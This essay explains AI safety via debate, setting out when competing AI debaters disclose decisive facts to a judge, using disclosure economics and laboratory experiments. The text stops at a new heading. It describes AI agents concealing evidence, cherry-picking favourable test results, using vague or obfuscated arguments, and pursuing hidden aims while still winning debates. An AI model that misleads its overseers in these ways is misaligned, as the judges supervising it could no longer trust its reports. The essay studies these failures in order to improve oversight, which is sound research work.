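# When debate between AI agents leaves decisive facts hidden from the judge

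## How debate is supposed to inform a judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI agents argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which agent is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it as a way to train systems more capable than the people training them. An agent that can win by exposing its opponent's mistakes will look for them, so the judge should hear of things that a single agent might have left out. The judge most needs to hear of decisive facts, meaning those that would change or settle the verdict if the judge knew and understood them, but rivalry between the agents does not guarantee this.

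### Work the judge cannot check

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works only if people can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. In *Writeup*, their account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. They also cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip the human evaluator saw. Researchers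 call the general problem scalable oversight.

Work can be too long for a judge to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that reading those lines would take more than 13 work-years. Nobody has to read them, because a fairly simple program called a kernel can check the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one both accepted it. The kernel takes the judge's place, and people need only confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

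The answers to most questions can't be checked mechanically. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the examples of writing quality, open-ended research, and whether code that passes its tests is also maintainable. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, with an AI model in place of the human raters.) The post adds that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that large language models (LLMs) read and write, which is too much for people to judge quickly. A human or AI judge still has to evaluate such work, and needs help to do it.

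### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues start from the observation that tasks differ in how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some of them. Others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can judge but not perform. Harder still are answers with flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may itself be mistaken, and then someone has to point that out as well. Debate lets the exchange run on until what remains in dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. The basic game goes as follows:

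1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent learns to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge's verdict serves as the training reward. One model can play both sides and improve against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go and chess. Because human time is limited, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its answer from step 2.

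The paper's example is a choice of vacation. Alice, the first agent, recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. After Bob's opening, the judge might have felt sure of Bali because they had not remembered the passport. One statement later, they might have felt sure of Alaska because they did not know about the expedited service. A debate should therefore end when an agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge feels ready to rule.

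Neither agent lists everything relevant to the choice. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. One path can still establish a lot. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2³⁰, which is roughly a billion. The judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 30 splits they are arguing over one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and test one number, but Bob has had to know at every split where the error lay.

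The general result comes from complexity theory. Suppose a judge H works in polynomial time, meaning that its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent offers a supporting statement x for H to check, H can answer the questions in the class NP, where the answer is yes when H(q, x) = 1 for some x. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes only when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. When the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, in which the agents have unlimited computing power and the judge follows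 its procedure without error.

With a human judge, the proposal rests on the paper's stated assumption that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a liar facing an equally able opponent should lose. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. There is some reason to believe the assumption, because a liar has to keep the story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The proposed rules also make refutation easier, since an agent can win by refuting one of its opponent's arguments without answering the rest.

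Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and they name several ways it could fail. If one agent is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. The agents also have to reveal genuine evidence, since debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the coin stays covered. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The judge may also lack the knowledge to follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one agent says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and the judge knows hardly any of the words. In principle the agents can narrow the dispute to one small inference that anybody could check, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel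 uneasy about this, which is reasonable. Later work added the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are wrong but contain a flaw that no debater can find in feasible time.

The assumption also applies, strictly speaking, only to lies. An opponent can attack a false statement, but when one agent leaves out a fact, the judge learns it only if the other agent knows it and has a reason to mention it.

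### Variants of the game

In the 2018 game, the agents choose their own answers. Many experiments instead assign sides, giving one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. This ensures that one debater defends the correct answer, which isn't guaranteed in a real dispute. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have picked itself and the other has to oppose it.

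In some recent work, one agent answers a question and a second agent, the critic, is meant to find fault with the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one agent solves a mathematics problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model votes eight times. If six votes favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) allows the critic to agree with the answer, so the two agents need not be opponents.

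Cross-examination came out of the 2019 work at OpenAI, where dishonest debaters kept avoiding refutation by being vague. One of them argued that an iceberg's "displacement" grows when trapped air escapes, and counted the air as part of the iceberg or left it out depending on which step was challenged. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting a debater question separate copies of the opponent as it was earlier in the debate. Those copies cannot tailor their answers to what came later, and the questioner can show the judge any contradiction.

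Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, and the judge may question the agent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where an expert is sometimes dishonest and nobody contradicts it. That probably makes it a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper. They also examine open consultancy, where the agent argues for the answer it would itself choose, which is closer to everyday use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

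### Missing information and missing skill

In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge lacks information that the debaters have. The debaters have read a science fiction story, and the judge must answer a question about it without reading it. The judge relies on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations that the software verifies as verbatim. The stories average 27,700 characters, and in each round the debaters together can reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. The judges are able to understand the stories, so letting them read the full text would close the gap.

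Other judges have all the information but lack the skill or time to use it. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, judges see the whole programming problem and the proposed program, but cannot reliably tell whether the program works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also concealed no documents in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had a strong language model debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited people without expertise in those fields as judges. Lacking skill and lacking information are a little harder to separate in that study, since expertise consists partly of knowing facts.

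The original worry was about agents that reason better than the judge. In 2018 that was hard to arrange in a laboratory, because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the agents a source that the judge could not see, so that they would know more than the judge rather than reason better. Their own first test was a game in which agents revealed pixels from an image hidden from the judge. This substitution changes the problem, because a judge who lacks only information will often recognize the decisive fact when an agent quotes it, while a judge who lacks skill may have had the fact from the start and been unable to use it. Evidence that debate can supply missing information is therefore only weak evidence that it can make up for missing skill.

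### Four steps from a fact to a verdict

In an invented example, a county official must decide whether a bridge can stay open to trucks. The inspection file is 4,000 pages long, and only two AI agents can read it. One argues for keeping the bridge open and the other for closing it. Deep in the file, an ultrasonic test records a crack in a steel pin. A drawing elsewhere shows that if the pin broke, nothing else would hold up the span. Together these entries make up the decisive fact, which must get through four steps to affect the official's decision.

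For a debate to inform the judge of a decisive fact, at least one agent must know it. Both agents may overlook the test, even though the entries are in the file. Or the file may be split, with one agent getting the test results and the other the drawings, so that neither knows how much depends on the pin.

For the official to learn of the crack, the agent that found it must gain by showing it. The agent arguing for closure does, but if only its opponent has found the crack, the opponent does better to keep quiet, unless the official treats silence as a bad sign. Even the agent arguing for closure might win more easily by showing a photograph of alarming but harmless rust instead.

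The debate format must let the agent show the evidence to the official who is judging. A limit of 250 characters leaves room for a test reading, but perhaps not for the drawing and load calculation that explain why the reading matters. The official also needs some assurance that the quotation is genuine, because otherwise the other agent can deny that the quoted entry exists.

The judge must interpret the evidence correctly. An official with no engineering training may mistake the crack for ordinary wear, or believe a confident assurance that the neighboring pins would carry the load.

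If nobody mentions the pin, the official cannot tell from the transcript which of the first three steps failed. A correct ruling does not prove that the fact reached the official, who may have closed the bridge because of the rust. The following sections trace decisive facts through these four steps, starting with whether an agent gains by disclosure, where opposed interests ought to help the judge most.

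## When opposed interests force disclosure

Since about 1980, economists have studied how much an interested party will reveal when it can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) sets out the standard game. A sender knows the true state of the world, meaning everything that bears on the decision, and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The message is verifiable evidence, so it must be true, but it can be incomplete. It is defined as a set of states that includes the true one. A seller whose car is worth $300 may prove exactly that, prove only that it is worth at least $200, or say nothing, which is equivalent to naming every possible state. Whatever the state, the sender wants the receiver to choose as high an action as possible. In a debate, the agents are the senders and the judge is the receiver.

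### Unravelling with a single sender

Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth $100, $200, $300 or $400. The seller knows its value and can prove it at no cost, and the buyer pays whatever she expects the car to be worth. If no seller proved anything, she would pay the average, $250. Sellers of the $300 and $400 cars would then get a higher price by proving their value. The buyer realizes this, so she lowers her price for an unproved car to $150, which gives the seller of a $200 car a reason to prove its value too.

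| Sellers who stay silent | Price of an unproved car | Silent sellers who would gain by proof |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $250 | Those with $300 and $400 cars |
| Those with $100 and $200 cars | $150 | The one with the $200 car |
| The one with the $100 car | $100 | None |

The buyer ends up knowing the value of every car, including the one whose seller kept quiet, a result called unravelling. Vagueness doesn't help the seller either. Someone who proves only that a car is worth at least $200 gets $200 for it, because the owner of a better car would have proved more. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, traces the argument to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981.

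The seller in this story has no competitor. If unravelling always worked, the county official could question only the agent that wants the bridge open, treat every gap in its account as bad news, and infer from its silence that the pin is cracked. To do so, the official would have to know that the agent had read the file and which verdict it wanted. The official would also have to know that someone might have tested the pin, or the agent's failure to mention a test would not seem suspicious. Real buyers and officials may not reason this far, and laboratory experiments have tested whether people do.

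Unravelling also needs a receiver who can respond to small differences. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail when she has only a few possible actions. Suppose the seller asks a fixed $220 and the buyer can only accept or refuse. If every seller stays silent, the car is worth $250 on average, so she accepts, and no seller has a reason to say more. Half the time, the car is worth less than she paid. A judge who has to choose between two answers is in much the same position as this buyer.

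### A rival with proof

A second dealer, who also knows what the car is worth, wants the sale to fail. When the car is worth $100 or $200, the dealer proves it and the buyer refuses. When it is worth $300, the dealer can try to mislead her by proving only that it is worth no more than $300. If she takes that at face value, three values remain possible, and their average is $200, which is below the price. But the seller can then prove that the car is worth exactly $300. The buyer decides correctly even though she believes everything she is shown and draws no conclusions from silence.

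Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when rivalry forces disclosure. For every wrong decision the judge might make, some informed party must prefer the right one and be able to prove the facts that call for it. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica express the condition as a requirement that, in each possible state of the world, some sender wants the receiver to know that state. The exchange then cannot end in a wrong decision, because some party would still be able and willing to prove the facts that correct it.

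Milgrom and Roberts found that a strategically sophisticated judge who knows what matters and what the parties want may not need competition. For a judge who lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which reduces how much the judge has to know and how shrewdly the judge has to reason. This result is the best theoretical case for debate over consultancy, and unlike the 2018 assumption about lies, it covers omissions. The official does not need to have heard of pins, because the agent arguing for closure will bring them up, but does still need to understand the evidence.

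### How much proof the rivals need

In the car example, either side can prove the exact truth, which is rare in practice. Lipman and Seppi showed in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992) that full revelation is possible even when the parties can prove very little, and they listed trials and political debates among the applications. They then looked for rules of inference that lead a judge to the truth even if the judge knows hardly anything about the speakers' aims or strategies. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they found that "surprisingly little provability" is enough once the judge knows that the speakers want different things, because someone will always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference.

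An invented case shows how refutation can replace proof. Suppose no one can prove how many tonnes the bridge will carry, but anyone who has read the file can show that a particular wrong figure is wrong. One agent wants the official to think the limit is high, and the other wants the opposite. The official asks the first agent for a figure and accepts it unless the second refutes it, in which case the official assumes the lowest possible limit. If the first agent exaggerates, the second refutes the figure and the official assumes the lowest limit. If the first agent understates the limit, the official believes a lower figure than the true one. The first agent can therefore do no better than to state the true figure, even though no one can prove it.

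Debate is supposed to work much like this on questions too large for the judge, and it seems to require little proof. But the opponent must know which claims are false, and somebody must be able to refute each one in a way the judge can check.

### Choosing what to investigate

Agents often have to decide what to investigate before they know what they will find. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) models that choice. Each sender designs an investigation to be as revealing or as vague as it likes, and the receiver sees both the design and the result. The results are independent of each other except that they all depend on the truth. The senders' payoffs add up to zero.

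In one of the paper's examples, a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 60 percent, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. A prosecutor working alone does best with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for two in seven of the innocent. Of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 20 innocent people then test positive, so a defendant who tests positive is exactly 60 percent likely to be guilty. The judge convicts all 50, including the 20 who are innocent, even though the prosecutor reported the test honestly and the judge interpreted it correctly.

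Now suppose a defense lawyer can order an investigation too. Either side can order one that reveals the whole truth, which yields 30 convictions. The defense can therefore keep average convictions from rising above 30, and the prosecutor can keep them from falling below it, so in any equilibrium the judge convicts 30 on average.

That does not yet show that the 30 defendants she convicts are the guilty ones. Suppose the defense's test leaves her in doubt about some defendants. The prosecutor can respond with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for a tiny share of innocent ones. A positive result is then such strong evidence that a doubtful result from the defense cannot lower her belief that the defendant is guilty below 0.6. She convicts all 30 guilty defendants and occasionally an innocent one, which brings the total above 30. Since that cannot happen in equilibrium,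 the defense must reveal everything.

Ravindran and Cui generalize this to any finite number of states and senders. There is always an equilibrium in which all senders reveal everything. They do so in every equilibrium if and only if preferences are "globally nonlinear", meaning that for every pair of states, at least one sender's payoff does not follow a straight line as the receiver's belief moves from one state to the other. If a sender's payoff follows a straight line, that sender cannot expect to gain from evidence, because the receiver's expected belief after an investigation equals her current belief.

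Such preferences are a special case in theory, but a designer could create them by accident. If there are two possible answers and each debater's reward is proportional to the probability the judge assigns to its answer, the debaters have linear payoffs. This model would then have an equilibrium in which neither debater investigates anything. Rewarding debaters only for winning avoids the problem.

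When the receiver chooses among a finite number of actions and there are no ties, every equilibrium gives her enough information to choose correctly, but it may give her nothing more. For example, if a cracked pin and a badly corroded one both call for closure, the official may close the bridge without learning which of them the county has to repair. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) similarly point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters present or how they frame them. A debater can therefore use these choices to pursue some other aim and still do well at its assigned task.

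The guarantee also depends on what the senders can investigate. Ravindran and Cui show that when the choice of investigations is very limited, zero-sum competition can leave the receiver knowing less than she would without it. One kind of test can be enough for full revelation if a sender may repeat it as often as it likes, as when a company chooses how many clinical trials to run. Fewer kinds of preferences guarantee full revelation when senders move in turn, as debaters usually do, than when they move at once. The model also assumes that senders can always investigate completely without spending money or effort, which is a strong assumption for a 4,000-page file and a stronger one for an open research question.

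### Silence that could be innocent

In the car market, the buyer knew that every seller had proof. The economists Ronald Dye and Hyun Song Shin studied senders who may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose that only half of the sellers have a certificate of value. If those whose certificates show $100 or $200 hide them, an unproved car comes from an uninformed seller twice as often as from one who is hiding something. The first kind is worth $250 on average and the second $150. The buyer should pay

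(0.5 × 250 + 0.25 × 150) / 0.75 ≈ $217.

At that price, the seller who could prove a value of $200 prefers to stay quiet and the seller who could prove $300 discloses, so unravelling stops halfway. If 90 percent of sellers had certificates, buyers would be more suspicious of silence, and the price of an unproved car would fall to about $146. Only sellers with certificates for $100 would then hide them.

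*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding a rival does not necessarily make a sender disclose more. In the paper's model, each sender may or may not have evidence, the senders' evidence is independent given the truth, and each sender's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the judge's belief. When sending a message does not itself lower a sender's payoff, each sender conceals exactly what it would have concealed without a rival. This is because, whatever the other sender reveals, a sender does best when its own message leaves the judge with the most favorable impression possible. The judge still gains from a second sender because she also hears the evidence it discloses.

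If only the agent arguing to keep the bridge open found the ultrasonic test, having an opponent does little to reveal it. Proof of what the agent had seen would help more. With a log of the pages each agent opened, the official could ask what was on page 2,310, and the agent's silence about that page would look suspicious. Debate experiments that give both debaters the same text partly provide this proof, but a debater can have a text without noticing what matters in it.

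### Facts without proof, and proof with a price

When an agent cannot prove a fact, having an opponent may not help establish it. If the agent arguing for closure reports a worried remark that an inspector made but never wrote down, its opponent will deny it, and each agent would have made the same claim whatever the inspector had told them. Such claims are cheap talk, and Kartik and colleagues note that allowing cheap talk would change none of their disclosure results.

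Evidence that proves only part of a claim raises a different problem, because a sender can choose what to learn. In Escudé's single-sender model, the sender investigates in private and then reports under limits on how far she can misstate what she found. If she can prove something better than what the receiver already believes, the receiver learns everything she has learned, so she influences the decision only through what she chose not to find out. If she cannot, then in one of the equilibria she likes best, she learns nothing and passes nothing on.

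In this model, the receiver does best when the sender can prove that the state is certainly good but cannot verify anything weaker. Partial good news is then of little use to the sender, so she investigates fully. The sender would prefer a test like the lone prosecutor's, with its 20 unlucky innocents. An AI agent could do something similar by reading only until its case looked strongest. It would then have nothing to conceal, and only an opponent who read further could supply what it had left unread.

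Proof may also cost money. Suppose every seller can get a certificate for $60. If the buyer expects no certificate for cars worth $100 or $200, she pays $150 for an uncertified car. The seller of the $200 car would keep only $140 after paying for a certificate, and so stays silent, as she expected. If she instead expects silence only from the seller of the $100 car, she offers $100 for an uncertified car, and the seller of the $200 car pays for proof. Either expectation can therefore turn out to be correct, and what the seller reveals depends on which one the buyer holds.

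Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly, the judge can be worse off with two senders than with one, even if the senders want opposite verdicts. A sender that stays silent to avoid the cost leaves the judge with a lower opinion of its case than its evidence deserves. But it expects a well-informed rival's evidence to correct part of that error, so it gains less by disclosing its own. Each sender therefore reveals no more than it would alone, and often less.

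Costs of concealment have the opposite effect. They lead each sender to disclose more if its rival does, and an additional sender then always helps the judge. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims, among other things. In a debate with a length limit, the main drawback of showing evidence is probably the space it takes, since an agent that quotes the test has less room for the photograph of rust. Penalizing an agent when a later audit finds that it withheld relevant evidence would encourage disclosure.

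### Silence that suits both agents

Two agents can disagree about the verdict and still both want to keep a fact from the judge. Suppose the winner earns 1, but the official may dismiss the case if the inspection file is unreliable, in which case neither agent earns anything. If the agents are evenly matched, each expects to earn 0.5 by continuing to argue and nothing by revealing that the file is unreliable, so neither reveals it. The condition in Milgrom and Roberts fails here because neither agent prefers dismissal, which is the right decision.

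The remedy here is to give each agent 0.5 when the official dismisses the case. Payoffs then always add up to 1, and whichever agent expects to lose will expose the file.

Shared interests can be less obvious than this. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Sourav Bhattacharya and Arijit Mukherjee in which a sender's favorite verdict may lie in the middle of the range. In that model, the judge can be worse off when a sender becomes more likely to have evidence, but only if the senders rank some of the verdicts in the same order. Ravindran and Cui find that when zero-sum preferences would guarantee full revelation, preferences close to them guarantee nearly full revelation. The guarantee also holds when senders with other interests are added, as long as some group of senders still has suitable zero-sum payoffs.

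### Blind spots and missing answers

No incentive can make an agent disclose a fact that neither agent has found. When one model plays both sides of a debate, its copies may well overlook the same things. Suppose each agent has an even chance of finding the crack in the pin. If they search independently, the agent for closure finds it half the time and shows it to the official. A quarter of the time only its opponent finds it, and a quarter of the time neither does. If they are copies that always find or miss the same things, half the time both find the crack and the agent for closure shows it, and the other half neither finds it.

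The official therefore hears about the crack in half of cases whether the agents are independent or perfect copies, but the possible remedies for the other half differ. If the agents are independent, cross-examination or a penalty for concealment might recover the quarter of cases in which one agent is hiding the test. Perfect copies leave no such cases to recover, so the official would need a different model or another way of searching the file. Actual copies probably fall between these extremes, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Some facts are also divided among agents so that no single agent could recognize them as decisive, and better incentives to speak would not be enough to bring those out.

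Both agents may also be defending wrong answers. Suppose one argues for opening the bridge to all trucks and the other for closing it to all trucks, when the right decision is to admit trucks under 20 tonnes. Each has reason to show what is wrong with the other's answer, and the official may come to doubt both. But neither gains by producing the load calculation that supports a limit. Experiments that assign one debater the correct answer exclude this situation.

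A wider choice of verdicts would help if the agents' rewards changed with it. Suppose the official can set any weight limit, and one agent earns more when the limit is higher while the other earns more when it is lower. If the official is about to close the bridge entirely, the agent that favors trucks now gains by proving that light trucks are safe. If the official is about to open it to all traffic, the other agent gains by proving that heavy trucks are unsafe. Whenever the official is about to set a wrong limit, one agent would prefer the right one, even though neither set out to argue for it.

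## What people reveal in laboratory persuasion experiments

Unravelling happens only if receivers treat silence as bad news and senders expect them to. Economists have tested both conditions by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play senders and receivers in a laboratory. These experiments are much simpler than a real debate. The fact is usually a single number, the sender already has it, and the receiver would understand it at once. If people hide facts or misread silence even in these experiments, they will probably do so in harder cases too.

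### One sender with a number to hide

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran one of the simplest tests. At Harvard Business School, 324 people played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. Each time, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. In theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

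Senders reported more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 percent of the 3s, but only 44.5 percent of the 2s and 11 percent of the 1s. In the sessions without feedback, receivers who got no report guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern with another 84 people and numbers from 1 to 10. In that experiment, hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4 on average.

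After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had done. Senders' estimates of the average guess were about right. Receivers knew that senders almost never reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. In one set of sessions, receivers thought senders had reported 32 percent of the 2s, when the true figure was about 50 percent. Receivers therefore overestimated how likely silence was to mean a 2 or a 3.

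The groups also differed in what they could learn from round to round. One group of 114 kept the same roles throughout, and another of 120 switched roles at random. Receivers in these two groups never learned the hidden numbers, and neither group reached the outcome that theory predicts. Many people who hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers. This may be because receivers have the harder task of imagining what senders would have done with each possible number. A third group of 90 also switched roles, but saw the number and the receiver's guess after every round. Receivers in this group made similar overestimates at first but had almost stopped by the last 15 rounds.

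General statistics did not have this effect. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the second group how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, enough to work out the average hidden number. The receivers' guesses did not fall over the next five rounds.

A judge of AI work would rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in this experiment, because debates are held precisely when nobody can easily find out what an agent left out. Developers could still train judges on questions whose answers they know, and show them after each verdict what the agents had withheld. Judging by the experiment, a general warning that agents disclose selectively would probably help less.

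### Senders who stop reasoning too early

The senders in that experiment mostly reasoned well, hiding 2s because they correctly expected receivers to overestimate them. But unravelling can also fail because of senders, as Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) show in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*. Their earlier experiment, published in 2015, had no human receivers. Subjects played workers of differing productivity, and each decided whether to pay a fee to reveal it. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus the fee, while those who concealed it earned the average productivity of everyone who concealed.

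That formula works like a receiver who always draws the right conclusion from silence. Even so, only slightly more than half of the workers in the main version revealed their productivity, although theory predicted that 83.3 percent would.

Benndorf and colleagues think people stop reasoning after a step or two. In the car market described earlier, the seller of the $200 car gains by proving its value only if the sellers of better cars prove theirs, so the seller has to predict their decisions first. In the 2015 experiment, workers who needed more of these steps were less likely to reveal their information.

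In their newer experiment, Benndorf and colleagues made these predictions unnecessary for some workers. These workers had five minutes to decide, could see everyone else's current choices, and could change their minds as often as they liked. The screen showed what each option would pay, and only the final choices counted. Some groups also faced a lower fee. With a high fee, one productive worker who stubbornly concealed could make concealment worthwhile for less productive workers and stop the process, but no single worker could do this with a low fee. When the low fee was combined with visible choices, 95 percent of workers revealed.

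So people can get close to full disclosure when they can see it happening and have little to lose by it. Debaters who take turns can see what the other has disclosed so far, but not how the judge is interpreting their silence, unless the judge announces a provisional verdict during the debate.

### Rivals who hold different facts

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added a second sender to the game that Jin and colleagues had used. At the University of Nottingham, 173 people played 30 rounds without feedback, some with one sender and some with two. When there were two senders, each drew a separate number, and the receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. Only one of the two senders earned money from the round, and the preferred sender had a 75 percent chance of being that one.

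| Number drawn | Share reported with one sender | Share reported with two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Receivers nearly always preferred a sender who reported to one who stayed silent, which gave senders a reason to report middling numbers. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62. Receivers failed to notice the drop. Their average guess about a hidden number hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.23, so their average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62.

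Receivers with two senders still earned more than those with one, since they had fewer hidden numbers to guess and could favor the sender who had reported. When Sheth removed the benefit of choosing between senders from the calculation, the gain was smaller and at the edge of statistical significance. Receivers guessed about the same for a blank message whether the other sender had reported a number or stayed silent, though Sheth had expected a blank message to look more suspicious next to a reported number.

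Sheth's receivers were given a reported number and had nothing to work out, but evidence in a debate is seldom that complete. *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang, 2018) describes an experiment, conducted with the economist Stefan Penczynski, in which buyers had to judge evidence selected by sellers. At the University of Mannheim, 160 students traded goods worth between 200 and 1,000 points. The seller knew a good's value and received ten noisy estimates of it, with a standard deviation of 100 points. The seller could show the buyer any of these estimates but could not alter them. The rules made it best for buyers to bid what they believed the good was worth. In some games a buyer faced one seller, and in others the buyer chose among four.

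| Average, in points except for the first row | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Excess of the shown estimates over the true value | 75 | 39 |
| Amount the buyer took off the shown average | 67 | 14 |
| Overbid | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's profit | 40.5 | 42.7 |

With four sellers, every row after the first refers to the seller the buyer chose. Subtracting the one-seller figures does not give exactly the overbid shown, because the overbid also covers a few sellers who showed nothing.

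Sellers with rivals showed more estimates and a less flattering selection. But buyers corrected for only about a third of the bias when sellers competed, compared with most of it when they faced one seller. They overbid more, and the extra disclosure earned them almost nothing.

Practice may have helped buyers overbid less. The students swapped roles halfway through each game and saw the true value after every round. With four sellers, buyers in the first half overbid by 36 points on average, while those in the second half, who had already played as sellers, overbid by 15. However, the statistical evidence that buyers became more skeptical is weak.

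To find out why competition made buyers less careful, Zhang and Penczynski showed 93 new buyers evidence that sellers had chosen in the earlier sessions. In all three versions of this test, bids affected only the buyers' own earnings, so buyers could not reward sellers for their openness. In one version, buyers could not choose the seller, which removed any false sense of control that choosing might have given them. In another, the evidence came from sellers who had faced no rivals. Buyers took almost nothing off the shown average in all three versions, so none of these explanations accounted for their trust.

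Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that describing a situation as competitive was enough to make buyers less skeptical. They liken this to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. They conclude that buyers' naivety offset the benefit of the additional disclosure.

Verification may have a similar effect. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) studied two-part messages in which the receiver could verify only one part. Zhang cites its finding that receivers with more control over verification were less skeptical, even when senders had revealed the same information.

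A judge who knows an opponent is present might relax in the same way, assuming the opponent will expose anything missing. That assumption may be reasonable if the opponent is well informed and able to prove its case. The buyers at Mannheim were wrong to relax, because no seller there had evidence about another seller's good.

In a further version of the Mannheim game, sellers started with ten estimates and could pay 15 points for five more without the buyer knowing. They did so in about a third of cases. Of the 212 sellers who bought, only 13 revealed the purchase by showing more than ten estimates. The most common choice, made 77 times, was to show exactly ten, as if the seller had bought nothing and hidden nothing. Those ten estimates averaged about 54 points above the true value.

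An AI agent could do the same by running 15 searches or tests and presenting the 10 that suit its case. The judge would see a long list that seemed complete. Buyers in the one-seller market responded to the possibility by discounting the shown average a little more, and their bids were very close to the true value. With four sellers, they still overbid by 19 points.

### Opposed senders who can lie

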